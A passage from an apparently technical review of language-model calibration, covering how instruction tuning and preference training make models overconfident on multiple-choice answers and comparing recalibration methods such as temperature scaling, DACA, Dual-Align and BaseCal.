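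This account does not fit every image network. Hekler and colleagues found that a single temperature removed most of the calibration error in ConvNeXt, which was underconfident, so training had left room for an easy improvement. This may be because training recipes for such networks often include label smoothing, which discourages confidence near 1.

Exam questions are also a tiny part of the training text, so good calibration on average does not guarantee good calibration on exams. If exam questions make up 1% of all predictions, they can add at most 0.01 to the overall calibration error, even if the model's confidence is badly wrong on every one. Nakkiran and colleagues recognise this and assume that a model has also found the easy improvements on each test set separately. They consider this plausible when the test questions resemble a reasonably large part of the training text.

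The assumption may be reasonable even for rare material. If one token in a million were the answer to a lettered question, 850 billion tokens would contain 850,000 such answers. Temperature scaling needs far fewer examples to correct a model's confidence. But the theorems do not establish whether gradient descent will use these examples to do so.

### Test questions and training text

The fourth premise explains much of the variation between tests. Web pages and textbooks contain many quizzes with lettered options followed by an answer, so a lettered MMLU question resembles text the model has seen. The BIG-bench format without letters is probably less common. Kadavath and colleagues inserted "none of the above" mechanically, so it was right about as often as any other option. Writers of real tests may use it differently, and a model that had learned their habits would then be miscalibrated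 on the altered questions.

The argument doesn't apply off-distribution. A remapping that lowers the loss on ordinary text may raise it on an unusual test, so training doesn't specifically push the model towards the remapping that would calibrate it on that test. The model may still be calibrated there, but only if its confidence happens to carry over. Text about bags with exact numbers of marbles is probably off-distribution. Few writers describe a bag with 98 blue marbles and 99 red ones, and those who do choose the colour of the drawn marble to suit the story rather than at random.

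Selecting questions by difficulty can also make a model miscalibrated, even if the format is familiar. If a model is perfectly calibrated on a large set of questions and a researcher keeps only those it answered incorrectly, its accuracy on the remaining questions is zero at every level of confidence. Benchmark designers rarely filter this strictly, but they often choose questions that earlier models got wrong, and models that share the same errors will look overconfident on them.

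### Likely text and true answers

Even if all four premises hold, they show only that a model's probabilities match how text continues. In a quiz with an answer key, the next token after "Answer:" is the letter in the key, so the model is calibrated with respect to the key. Its confidence matches the truth to the extent that the key is correct.

A pretrained model can be poorly calibrated on questions about common misconceptions. Suppose 80% of the writers who discuss a question repeat the same false claim. A model that matches this text perfectly gives the false claim a probability of 0.8 and has the lowest possible log loss. On a test made up of such questions, its confidence would be around 0.8 and its accuracy zero. Remapping its probabilities to reduce the loss on the training text would not help, because 0.8 is already the right probability for that text.

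Nakkiran and colleagues therefore expect that base models may be miscalibrated on TruthfulQA, which they regard as unlike the training text in this respect. Yet Kadavath and colleagues found good calibration on TruthfulQA with lettered options. Their larger models were also at least as accurate there as their smaller ones, although earlier work had found that accuracy fell with size.

The format may explain this. Misconceptions that people repeat in conversation rarely appear as correct answers in a quiz's answer key, and listing a popular belief beside a less familiar fact suggests a trick question. The true answer can therefore be the most likely continuation of a quiz, even when the false one is the most likely continuation of a casual sentence. Any solved examples would strengthen the effect, since they come from the same test and show that the popular answer tends to be wrong. Kadavath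 and colleagues did not test this explanation.

A lettered format cannot help when the training text and the benchmark's answer key contain the same mistake. The model's wrong answer is then scored as correct, and its ECE stays low. Kadavath and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis does not separate "the truth" from "what humans say".

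## How instruction tuning changes answer probabilities

Instruction tuning usually makes a model much more confident in its multiple-choice answers but only a little more accurate, so a well-calibrated base model becomes overconfident. The size of the change varies widely between models, and studies disagree about which stage of training causes most of it.

### Size of the effect

The effect became widely known in March 2023, when OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 showed two calibration charts for the same subset of MMLU. The pretrained model had an ECE of 0.007, which rose to 0.074 after further training that included RLHF.

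The second figure is worse than it looks because the charts count all four options of each question. The ECE for the top answer alone would be about twice as high, or 0.15. GPT-4 answered about 86% of MMLU questions correctly, and a model with that accuracy would have an all-options ECE of only 0.07 even if it were certain of every answer. If the subset was about as hard as the full benchmark, the tuned model's ECE was close to the highest that overconfidence could produce.

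Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues made the same comparison for six pairs of open models and separated out the effect of the chat template, the set of markers that instruction-tuned models use to distinguish the user's text from their own replies. They ran each tuned model once with the plain prompt used for the base model and once with the template. The last column below is 1 minus the accuracy of the tuned model with the template, which is the ECE it would have if it gave every answer a probability of 1.

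| Model | Base | Tuned, plain prompt | Tuned, chat template | ECE if always certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 | 0.309 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 | 0.207 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 | 0.270 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 | 0.168 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 | 0.419 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 | 0.255 |

ECE rose for every pair. On average, tuning raised ECE by 0.131 and accuracy by 3.7 percentage points, and the template raised them by a further 0.027 and 1.1 points. The template accounts for about a sixth of the total increase in ECE, but its share ranges from almost nothing for Qwen3 4B to more than half for Llama 3.1 70B.

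The two Gemma models are at or near the limit in the last column, so they assigned a probability near 1 to nearly every answer they chose, right or wrong. The Llama models reached only about half that limit. Model family seems to matter more than size here, perhaps because each developer tunes its models differently.

In 2023 He and colleagues found a similar pattern in Llama models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Averaged over seven tasks, every tuned model had a higher ECE than its base model. Adding solved examples to the prompt largely corrected the base models' underconfidence but made little difference to the tuned models. In larger models, tuning improved accuracy less or even reduced it, but the loss of calibration did not shrink.

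### Whose answer it is

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suspect that the chat template matters because models are overconfident in answers that appear in their own replies, which they call ownership bias. To test this, they gave each tuned model a question and a proposed answer, with the answer placed in either the model's reply or the user's message, and prompted the model for its confidence in that answer.

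With the true/false format, average confidence in the same answer was 15.8 percentage points higher and ECE was 0.098 higher when the answer appeared in the model's own reply. When the model had to choose a phrase such as "somewhat high", the difference in confidence was 26.8 points.

Three of every four proposed answers were wrong, so anything that raised confidence in all of them was likely to raise ECE too. Ownership bias also can't explain the larger part of the effect, which appears without any template. The template's effect is inconsistent as well, since adding it in the true/false test raised ECE for three of the tuned models and lowered it for the other three.

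### Supervised tuning in many languages

Supervised tuning can worsen calibration without preference training, even in languages absent from the tuning data. In *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three base models on example requests and replies, then tested them on translated exam questions. One test, GlobalMMLU, has four-option questions in 42 languages.

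After instruction tuning, the ECE of Gemma 2 2B on GlobalMMLU rose from 0.051 to 0.317 with one dataset and to 0.185 with another. For Llama 3.1 8B, it rose from 0.023 to about 0.07 with either dataset, while accuracy improved by about one point. In Yoruba, which was not in the tuning data, confidence rose and accuracy stayed the same.

Gemma's base model had a low ECE partly because it was close to guessing. Its accuracy was 33%, and its answer probabilities had an average entropy of 1.79 bits, compared with 2 bits for four equally likely options. Tuning reduced the entropy to as little as 0.95 bits but raised accuracy to only 37%.

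Mistral 7B was a partial exception. Its ECE rose slightly on GlobalMMLU but fell from 0.150 to about 0.13 on MMLU-ProX, a test with up to ten options in 29 languages. Huang and colleagues scored the full text of each option instead of its letter, so probability could be split between different wordings of the same answer. Their ECEs are therefore not directly comparable with ECEs calculated from option letters.

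### Effects of each training stage

He and colleagues measured two models' confidence on MMLU at each stage of tuning. Llama 7B's confidence rose during supervised tuning and again during PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a reinforcement learning algorithm often used for RLHF. Mistral 7B's confidence did not change during supervised tuning but rose sharply during the DPO stage that followed. The supervised version of Mistral was the only tuned model in the study that kept its base model's calibration.

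The two models differed in pretraining, tuning data and preference training method, so we can't tell from this comparison which of these protected Mistral in the first stage. In *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) did their own training on Llama 7B, so they could vary the data and the method separately.

Researchers compared equal-sized samples from two instruction-tuning datasets: Alpaca, which an OpenAI model generated starting from 175 tasks written by people, and OpenAssistant, which volunteers wrote. Tuning on Alpaca harmed calibration more. On MMLU, the model trained on OpenAssistant was better calibrated than the base model after one pass through the data, but its calibration worsened with further passes. Longer training worsened calibration in almost every run.

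Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference to diversity, because Alpaca's replies are more alike in meaning, but they admit that this is mostly intuition. Alpaca's replies were also generated by a model, while people wrote those in the other set. Model-generated text tends to be more predictable, and training on predictable text could raise confidence by itself.

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes a model's original weights and trains a small number of added ones. Models trained this way were better calibrated than fully fine-tuned models, and extra passes through the data often changed their ECE by only about 0.001.

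Zhu and colleagues applied PPO to the model they had tuned on Alpaca and found no significant further increase in ECE. This conflicts with the rise in confidence that He and colleagues saw with the same base model and algorithm. One possible reason is that Zhu and colleagues used LoRA for PPO, which protected calibration in their own experiments. They also started from a model whose calibration had already been damaged by three passes through Alpaca. Their result is therefore only weak evidence that RLHF does not harm calibration.

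### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

Training on problems with checkable answers can also raise confidence. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). GRPO samples several solutions to each problem and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. The model's mean confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98 during training.

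The model's accuracy also rose, from 49.0% to 60.4% on average over five mathematics tests, and its ECE fell from 0.311 to 0.248. Ma and colleagues argue that the gain in accuracy hides growing overconfidence. They therefore also report positive calibration error, which counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy and which rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

These figures show the direction of the change more reliably than its size. Under the paper's formula, positive calibration error is part of ECE and cannot exceed it, yet the reported positive calibration error is 0.362 and the ECE is 0.248. The researchers may have averaged over only the overconfident predictions. The mean confidence of 0.98 also does not fit the reported ECEs. The trained model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, was 42.5%, so a mean confidence of 0.98 would require an ECE of at least 0.55. The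 reported value is 0.37, so the two results must come from different measures of confidence or different problems.

The experiment also differs from a test with option letters because the model wrote out its solutions. The model had already been instruction-tuned before the GRPO training began, so the results show what more reinforcement learning did to a tuned model, not what it would do to a well-calibrated base model.

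*Know When You're Wrong*, also from 2026, starts with Qwen3-4B-Instruct, whose original training ended with GRPO, and compares three kinds of further training on the same data. Supervised tuning restored good calibration. More GRPO narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy only by raising accuracy, and AUROC hardly changed.

Supervised tuning helped here because the training examples came from the same seven benchmark tasks as the tests and included questions about whether a given answer was right. Log loss on such examples directly penalises wrong confidence levels on the tasks being tested. General instruction data contain few examples of this kind, so training with the same loss can improve calibration in one study and worsen it in another.

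### Why maximising reward leads to certainty

Suppose a model cannot tell the questions in a certain group apart. Option A is right for 60% of them, B for 20%, and C and D for 10% each. If training gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the expected reward is

0.6 p(A) + 0.2 p(B) + 0.1 p(C) + 0.1 p(D),

where p is the probability that the model gives each letter. Calibrated probabilities of 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 earn an average of 0.42, while always answering A earns 0.60. The expected reward is linear in the probabilities, so moving probability from any other letter to A always increases it, and the optimum is p(A) = 1. Under log loss, the optimum would be the calibrated probabilities.

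Ma and colleagues prove a version of this for whole written solutions. They state that when rewards are 0 or 1 and nothing encourages variety, every optimal model gives a single correct solution a probability of 1. This is slightly too strong. An optimal model gives wrong solutions a probability of 0, but if a problem has two correct solutions, the model can split the probability between them and earn the same reward.

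Certainty about a correct solution is also well calibrated, so the proof alone does not explain overconfidence. The overconfidence arises on new questions. Ma and colleagues argue that a model trained to be certain on its training problems will remain nearly certain on similar ones, including those it answers incorrectly.

A common response is that the high probabilities may not be a fault. A base model's probability for A is a prediction about the next token, but after training on rewards it is the chance that the model will answer A. Someone who thinks A is 80% likely to be right and B 20% should answer A every time, because answering B one time in five would produce more wrong answers. The model's chance of giving an answer can therefore be near 1 even if it has learned that the answer is often wrong.

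If this is right, tuning should preserve much of the information about likely errors. The experiment by Ma and colleagues gives this some support. Average AUROC fell only from 0.796 to 0.749, so the probabilities still separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well.

However, asking the model directly does not reliably recover calibrated probabilities. In the true/false test by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, average ECE was 0.10 for the base models and 0.29 for the tuned models with the chat template. This is consistent with the argument, because "true" is also a reply, and a model trained to give the best reply should always say "true" when it judges an answer more likely right than wrong.

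*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) partly blames benchmarks for overconfidence. Most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same score as a wrong answer, so guessing never scores worse than abstaining. The paper also argues that developers train for what they measure and seldom measure calibration, which helps explain why they leave overconfidence uncorrected. This explanation applies less to multiple-choice tests, where the model has to choose an option anyway.

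### The KL penalty and temperature

Full certainty is the optimum only if nothing holds the model back. With the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, preference training on a single question maximises

Σₖ pₖ rₖ − β Σₖ pₖ log(pₖ / π_ref,ₖ),

where pₖ is the new probability of answer k, rₖ is its reward, and π_ref,ₖ is its probability under the starting model, also called the reference model. The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the two sets of probabilities are the same and grows as they move apart. The weight β sets the strength of the penalty.

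At the maximum, a small shift of probability from one answer to another must not change the total. The slope with respect to pₖ is

rₖ − β log(pₖ / π_ref,ₖ) − β,

and it has to be the same for every answer. Solving for pₖ gives

pₖ = π_ref,ₖ × exp(rₖ/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Training therefore multiplies each of the original probabilities by a factor that grows with the reward. A smaller β makes the differences between these factors larger, and as β approaches zero all the probability goes to the answer with the highest reward. DPO has the same optimum, because its loss comes from the same formula.

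Suppose the reward rises with the log of the original probability, so that rₖ = a log π_ref,ₖ for some positive number a. Then exp(rₖ/β) is π_ref,ₖ raised to the power a/β, and

pₖ ∝ π_ref,ₖ^(1 + a/β).

Temperature scaling raises each probability to the power 1/T and renormalizes, so setting T = 1 + a/β exactly reverses the change from instruction tuning. If the model was calibrated before tuning, it is calibrated again after scaling.

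For example, if the original probabilities are 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, and a/β is 1.5, then raising the probabilities to the power 2.5 and rescaling gives 0.92, 0.06, 0.01 and 0.01. The model chooses the same answer, but its confidence rises from 0.60 to 0.92 with no gain in accuracy. Temperature scaling with T = 2.5 restores the original probabilities.

This kind of sharpening also fits the GPT-4 charts, where the bins from 10% to 40% stayed much closer to the diagonal after tuning than those from 60% to 90%. Suppose a question has original probabilities of 0.45, 0.35, 0.10 and 0.10. Raising these to the power 2.5 and renormalizing gives 0.63, 0.34, 0.015 and 0.015. If the original probabilities were right, the new probability is 0.18 too high for the first option but only 0.01 too low for the second.

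A reward proportional to the log of the original probability is a convenient assumption, but real rewards need not follow it. Suppose instead that a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and the starting model is calibrated. The expected reward for each answer is then its original probability. With β = 0.2, a T of 2.8 restores the original ratio between options that started at 0.6 and 0.2, but options that started at 0.97 and 0.01 need a T of 2.0. A single temperature would still remove much of the overconfidence, but not all of it.

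Temperature scaling fails more seriously when the reward is largely unrelated to the original probabilities. Suppose raters like option B, so its factor exp(r/β) is 6 while the other options have a factor of 1. The original probabilities of 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 become 0.30, 0.60, 0.05 and 0.05. The model now chooses B, and no temperature can make A the top choice again. A reward that differs from question to question causes a similar problem, since each question then needs its own T.

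The derivation also assumes that training reaches the optimum and covers the question being tested. Preference data consist mostly of longer replies to ordinary requests, not answers to multiple-choice questions, so the formula can describe the change in option-letter probabilities only if the sharpening carries over from those replies.

### Preference collapse

Xiao and colleagues argue that the sharpening does carry over. They start from preference collapse, in which a model favours one of two replies more strongly than people do. Write y₁ for the preferred reply and y₂ for the other. Collapse means that

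π(y₁) / (π(y₁) + π(y₂)) > the share of people who prefer y₁.

Under the KL formula, this effect can be large even if training works perfectly. Reward models are usually trained on the assumption that the share of people who prefer y₁ to y₂ is 1 / (1 + exp(r₂ − r₁)). If 70% prefer y₁, the difference in reward is log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. Training divides this difference by β, so two replies that were equally likely at the start end up with a 70/30 split, as among the raters, only if β = 1. With β = 0.1, a common choice, the odds become (0.7/0.3)¹⁰, or about 4,800 to 1.

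According to Xiao and colleagues, the same tendency makes a model put nearly all its probability on one letter in multiple-choice questions, whether or not that letter is right. They tested four tuned models and found top-answer ECEs between 0.142 and 0.201. These results fit the explanation but do not test it, because the researchers did not measure whether models with more preference collapse were also more overconfident on option letters. They also selected these models for their poor calibration and left out the official Llama 3.1 8B, which had decent calibration in their tests.

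Preference collapse during its own training can't explain why Vicuna 7B, one of the four models, had an ECE of 0.142. Xiao and colleagues list it as an RLHF model, but its developers trained it only to imitate conversations that users had shared from ChatGPT. It may have picked up some of ChatGPT's habits that way.

### Reward models that favour confident wording

A reward model may also prefer replies that express high confidence. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* using RewardBench, a set of requests, each paired with a better and a worse reply. They made two copies of the same reply, then added a confidence score between 7 and 10 to one and between 0 and 3 to the other.

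For the better replies, the reward model ArmoRM rated the high-confidence copy above the low-confidence copy in 2,884 cases and below it in 89. High confidence may be appropriate for a good reply, but ArmoRM also favored it for the worse replies, by 2,598 to 374. When Leng and colleagues gave the worse reply a high confidence score and the better reply a low one, ArmoRM rated the worse reply higher in 59% of pairs, compared with 8% without the scores. Tulu 2, a DPO model that can also serve as a reward model, had a weaker bias and favored the high-confidence copy about 60% of the time.

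The effect on trained models is less consistent. In the 2024 version of *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, ordinary PPO reduced Llama 3 8B's ECE from 0.208 to 0.173 on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. The model stated its confidence as a number. Accuracy also rose, which lowers the highest ECE an overconfident model can have. ECE stayed at about 73% of that maximum, so overconfidence hardly changed by this measure.

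PPO did more harm when some of the training prompts requested a confidence score, which let the biased reward model grade the scores directly. ECE rose to 0.222, or 99% of the limit. AUROC fell from 0.59 to 0.51, so the stated confidence was almost useless for spotting errors.

These experiments explain how a model can learn to state high confidence, but not why the probabilities of option letters change, because the reward model scores only the text of a reply. Training on confident wording might also raise the letter probabilities, but Leng and colleagues did not test this.

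### Training on choices and training on format

Supervised tuning still minimises log loss, so arguments about reward cannot explain why it sometimes causes overconfidence. To find the cause, He et al. trained a base model, Llama 7B, on an artificial task in which it had to pick the option containing a given English word. They chose this model because it initially got only 70% right, which left room for it to improve.

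They used six versions of the training to separate the choice of answer from the format of the reply:

| Method | Format only | Choice only | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised tuning | Loss on the opening bracket before the letter | Loss on the letter | Loss on both |
| DPO | Same letter, with "(A)" preferred to "It's (A)" | Same format, different letters | Different formats and letters |

On MMLU, training on format alone taught the model to begin its answer with a bracket and left its accuracy, confidence and ECE close to those of the base model given five solved examples. Training on choices, alone or together with format, made the model overconfident. DPO on choices alone had the strongest effect.

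Every question in the artificial task has an obvious answer for a model that has learned the rule, so high confidence is appropriate. Calibration suffers when the model is equally confident on MMLU, where many questions remain difficult. Ordinary instruction data may have a similar effect, since most of the example replies give an answer without expressing doubt.

Repeated training on a small dataset could add to the problem. Zhu and colleagues saw calibration worsen with extra passes through the tuning data, much as image classifiers become overconfident after fitting their training set. Huang and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may also harm calibration by making a network's internal representations of different inputs more alike. Earlier work found that fine-tuning has this effect, and theoretical work links it to worse calibration on unfamiliar data, but Huang and colleagues did not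 measure it in their own models.

He et al. describe their training schemes only as a proof of concept. They used one model with 7 billion parameters and a task where a single token marks the format. In ordinary conversation, the wording of a reply and its content are much harder to separate, and they did not know how to train one without changing the other.

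## Recalibrating instruction-tuned models

If instruction tuning mostly sharpens a model's answer probabilities, dividing the option logits by a single temperature should correct much of the resulting miscalibration. Kadavath and colleagues tried this in 2022 on a chat model they trained with RLHF from their own base models. The model looked badly miscalibrated, but the same temperature, 2.5, largely fixed the problem on three evaluations.

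The paper describes this as a quick experiment and gives calibration charts but no ECE values. It also warns that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort the probabilities in ways that a temperature can't repair. Later tests on other models show that the right temperature varies a good deal between tasks, and that a handful of labelled questions is often too few to find it.

### Fitting with five examples

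He and colleagues recalibrated Llama-2-Chat 70B on each of their seven tasks, using only five labelled questions per task (or per subject on MMLU). They tried the fixed temperature of 2.5, ordinary temperature scaling, and kernel density estimation, which estimates the share of right answers at each confidence level by smoothing over the labelled examples. They also proposed fitting the temperature to the base model's probabilities instead of the right answers. This method picks the T that minimises

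Σᵢ KL(base model's probabilities for question i ‖ tuned model's probabilities at T),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the same measure of difference that preference training uses as a penalty.

Five labels provide little information about accuracy. A model that is right 90% of the time gets all five questions right in 59% of samples, and fitting the temperature to such a sample makes an overconfident model even more confident. The base model, by contrast, provides a target probability for every option of every question. If tuning had raised the original probabilities to the power 2.5 and rescaled them to sum to 1, one question would be enough to recover T = 2.5.

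Fitting the temperature to the base model was the only method that reduced ECE on all seven tasks. On OpenBookQA, ordinary temperature scaling and kernel density estimation both made calibration worse. The temperatures fitted to the base model ranged from 1.25 on OpenBookQA to 3.62 on a test of recognising toxic comments, with 1.29 on HellaSwag and 3.05 on TruthfulQA. By that standard, a temperature of 2.5 is far too high for some tasks and too low for others.

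He and colleagues also list results for each of the 57 MMLU subjects, which average out as follows:

| Correction | Average ECE | Subjects made worse |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.4% | – |
| Kernel density estimation | 23.2% | 39 |
| Ordinary temperature scaling | 15.0% | 23 |
| Fixed T = 2.5 | 11.2% | 15 |
| T fitted to the base model | 9.6% | 8 |

A temperature borrowed from another company's model gave better calibration than one fitted to five labels. Even the best method worsened calibration in some subjects, raising ECE in high-school biology from 8.6% to 19.0%. Part of the remaining error is probably noise, because the smallest subjects have only 100 test questions. With ten questions in each of ten bins, even a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of around 10%.

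### The base model as a reference

He and colleagues' method needs correct answers only for the solved examples in its prompts. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, by Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), drops those examples and fits the temperature on unlabelled questions. They found that matching the base model's confidence on every question can make the tuned model underconfident.

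Suppose the base model is calibrated, with an accuracy of 60% and an average confidence of 0.60. Tuning then raises accuracy to 68%. If scaling gave the tuned model the base model's confidence on each question, its average confidence would also be 0.60, so its ECE would be at least 0.08. The difference in accuracy comes entirely from questions where the two models choose different options.

Questions on which the tuned and base models disagree also push the temperature up. Suppose the tuned model has logits of 5, 0, 0 and 0, so it chooses A, while the base model gives A a probability of only 0.10. Scaling can't bring A below 0.25, because A always keeps the largest logit, so the closest match is an infinite temperature, which makes all four options equally likely. Luo and colleagues state that this happens whenever the base model gives the tuned model's choice a probability below 1/K, where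 K is the number of options, but there are exceptions. With tuned logits of 3.1, 3, 0 and 0 and base probabilities of 0.20, 0.70, 0.05 and 0.05, the base model gives the tuned model's choice less than 1/4, yet the best temperature is about 1.45. Because a single temperature applies to all the questions, a few extreme disagreements can raise it well above the value that suits the rest.

Disagreement-aware confidence alignment (DACA) fits the temperature T only on questions where the instruction-tuned model and its base model choose the same option. He et al. matched the two models on every question and still improved calibration on every task, perhaps because tuning had barely changed the accuracy of the largest Llama 2 model.

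The table compares DACA with temperature scaling fitted to labelled answers. MedMCQA consists of medical exam questions, and MathQA of mathematical word problems.

| Tuned model | Test | Uncorrected ECE | DACA | Fitted with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | MMLU | 16.4% | 8.4% | 8.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | MMLU | 23.7% | 8.6% | 9.7% |
| Yi 1.5 34B | MMLU | 16.2% | 9.5% | 8.6% |
| Llama 3 70B | MMLU | 12.9% | 7.8% | 8.4% |
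| Llama 3 70B | MedMCQA | 19.8% | 3.5% | 3.6% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | MedMCQA | 21.8% | 3.9% | 4.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | MathQA | 15.2% | 7.5% | 3.0% |

The MMLU comparison favours DACA, because the method that uses labels had fewer than 30 questions per subject on average. The MMLU calibration errors are also averaged over small subjects, so noise keeps them all well above zero. MedMCQA is a fairer test because its labelled set is much larger, and there DACA did about as well as fitting with labels. The exception was Qwen2.5-Math, for which using labels removed considerably more of the error.

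DACA depends on the base model being calibrated on the questions where the two models agree. A model that is well calibrated overall may not be calibrated on these questions, because agreement is evidence that an answer is right. Suppose the base model has confidence 0.6 on 100 questions and gets 60 right, and the tuned model agrees with it on 70 of them, of which 50 are right. Accuracy on those 70 is 71%, so a temperature that matches the base model's 0.6 is too high for them. The fit excludes the other 30 questions, although the same temperature applies to them.

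The reference model can come from another developer. Luo and colleagues recalibrated GPT-4o on MedMCQA using small base models from Meta, Alibaba and Google, and its ECE fell from 21.2% to between 7.0% and 8.0%, depending on the reference. The best result came from Gemma 3 12B, whose own ECE was also the lowest of the three.

They also tested versions of Llama 3.1 8B from successive stages of the same tuning process, which is relevant to the warning from Kadavath and colleagues. On MedMCQA, DACA reduced ECE from 14.9% to 4.6% after supervised tuning, from 25.1% to 5.4% after DPO, and from 25.2% to 6.0% after a final stage of reinforcement learning on checkable answers. The error left after scaling grew slightly with each stage, but a single temperature still removed most of the original error. These results cover only one small model on one test, and the last training stage hardly changed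 the model's calibration before scaling. Much heavier reinforcement learning could therefore still be a problem.

### Using the questions where models disagree

Two methods from January 2026 use the questions that DACA leaves out. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies a model's output layer to its internal state after every layer, which gives option probabilities at each depth. The probabilities from the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B stay close throughout when the two versions choose the same answer, but diverge abruptly at an intermediate layer when they choose different answers.

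Their method, Dual-Align, applies softmax to the chosen option's logits from that layer onwards and computes the entropy of the result. This entropy is low when a few layers dominate, and in tuned models very low entropy tends to accompany extreme confidence. Dual-Align picks a single T that brings both this entropy and the final probabilities close to the base model's. It gives the entropy more weight on questions where the two models diverge more abruptly.

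| Tuned model, MMLU | Uncorrected ECE | DACA | Dual-Align | Fitted with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.8% | 7.8% | 2.9% | 1.5% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 16.7% | 5.1% | 2.4% | 2.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.8% | 16.8% | 5.2% | 5.2% |

For Llama 3.1 8B, matching only the final probabilities on all questions gave an ECE of 10.3%, hardly better than no correction, which supports the earlier argument for leaving out disagreements. Dual-Align's results are strong, but it is not obvious why entropy across layers should lead to the right temperature. The supporting theorem bounds calibration error by the mismatch in entropy plus a constant that depends on the base model, so even a perfect match doesn't guarantee calibration. Finding the split separately for each question may also matter less than the paper claims. Always starting three quarters of the way through the network gave an ECE of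 2.8%, while the full method scored 2.4% in one table and 2.9% in another.

*BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) calibrates a tuned model without a temperature or labels. The tuned model answers the question, and the base model's probability for that answer becomes the confidence. This requires running the base model on every answer. To reduce compute, a second version trains a linear map from the tuned model's final internal state to the base model's, then applies the base model's output layer.

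On MMLU, Tan and colleagues tested three tuned models with uncorrected ECEs from 0.107 to 0.257. Running the base model reduced these to between 0.038 and 0.047, compared with 0.047 to 0.070 for DACA and 0.034 to 0.089 for the linear map. The base model gives low probabilities to answers it would not have chosen, which could cause underconfidence, but the effect seems to have been small.

Their comparison with labelled temperature scaling is less reliable. They report an ECE of 0.226 for Qwen2.5 7B on MMLU after this scaling, whereas Luo and colleagues got 0.087 for the same model in 2025 with very few labels. The two studies may have measured the model's confidence differently.

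### Predicting the temperature

A developer may not know in advance which tasks users will bring. Thermometer, a 2024 method by Shen and colleagues, addresses this by training an auxiliary model to estimate temperatures for tasks outside its training data. *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that predicts a separate temperature for every token. The method adds one small layer that takes the model's final internal state as input, and trains this layer on general instruction data unrelated to the test tasks.

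Their loss treats right and wrong predictions differently. If the model's most probable token is the correct one, the loss is the usual log loss, multiplied by 1 − α. If it is not, the target becomes an equal probability for every token in the vocabulary, with weight α. Let q be the chance that the top token is right. With a large vocabulary and no restriction on the form of the probabilities, the loss is lowest when the top token has a probability of about

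q(1 − α) / (q(1 − α) + (1 − q)α).

At α = 0.5 this equals q, the calibrated value. When q = 0.7, α = 0.1 gives 0.95 and α = 0.6 gives 0.61, so raising α lowers overall confidence.

| Chat model, MMLU | Uncorrected ECE | Single temperature | Temperature per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.298 | 0.270 | 0.125 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.228 | 0.175 | 0.092 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.141 | 0.093 | 0.050 |

The single temperature did poorly partly because Xie and colleagues fitted it to every token of ordinary replies, few of which are answers to questions. Much of the new method's advantage also seems to come from its loss. For Llama 2 7B, per-token temperatures trained with ordinary log loss gave an ECE of 0.226, not far below the 0.270 for a single temperature. The special loss reduced it to 0.125. The experiments don't show how well a single temperature would do with the same loss.

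These gains hold on a task outside the fitting data, but the test tasks influenced the choice of α. Xie and colleagues kept α = 0.5 after finding that 0.6 worked better on MMLU but worse on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with free-form answers.

### Fine-tuning for calibration

Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned their four preference-trained models on 3,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, MedMCQA and OpenBookQA to minimise the log loss on the correct answer's letter. They call this calibration-aware fine-tuning, although the version they report has no separate calibration term, because adding one made little difference. For comparison, they chose a temperature for each model by minimising ECE on held-out data.

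The table gives top-answer ECE on 2,000 other questions from the same sources and on ARC-Challenge, a school science test not used for training.

| Model | Same sources: uncorrected | Temperature | Fine-tuned | ARC: uncorrected | Temperature | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Tulu 8B | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.069 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 | 0.085 | 0.022 | 0.033 |
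| Olmo2 7B | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 | 0.133 | 0.116 | 0.023 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 | 0.132 | 0.099 | 0.042 |

On questions from the same sources, fine-tuning cut ECE from 14–20% to 2–7% and raised accuracy by one to four percentage points. It had the lowest top-answer ECE for every model, but temperature scaling had lower class-wise ECE for all four. Both corrections carried over to ARC to some extent, though fine-tuning was more dependable. It was clearly better than temperature scaling for Olmo2 and Mistral, equal for Tulu and slightly worse for Vicuna. In comparisons judged by GPT-4, the fine-tuned models' ordinary replies were about as good as before.

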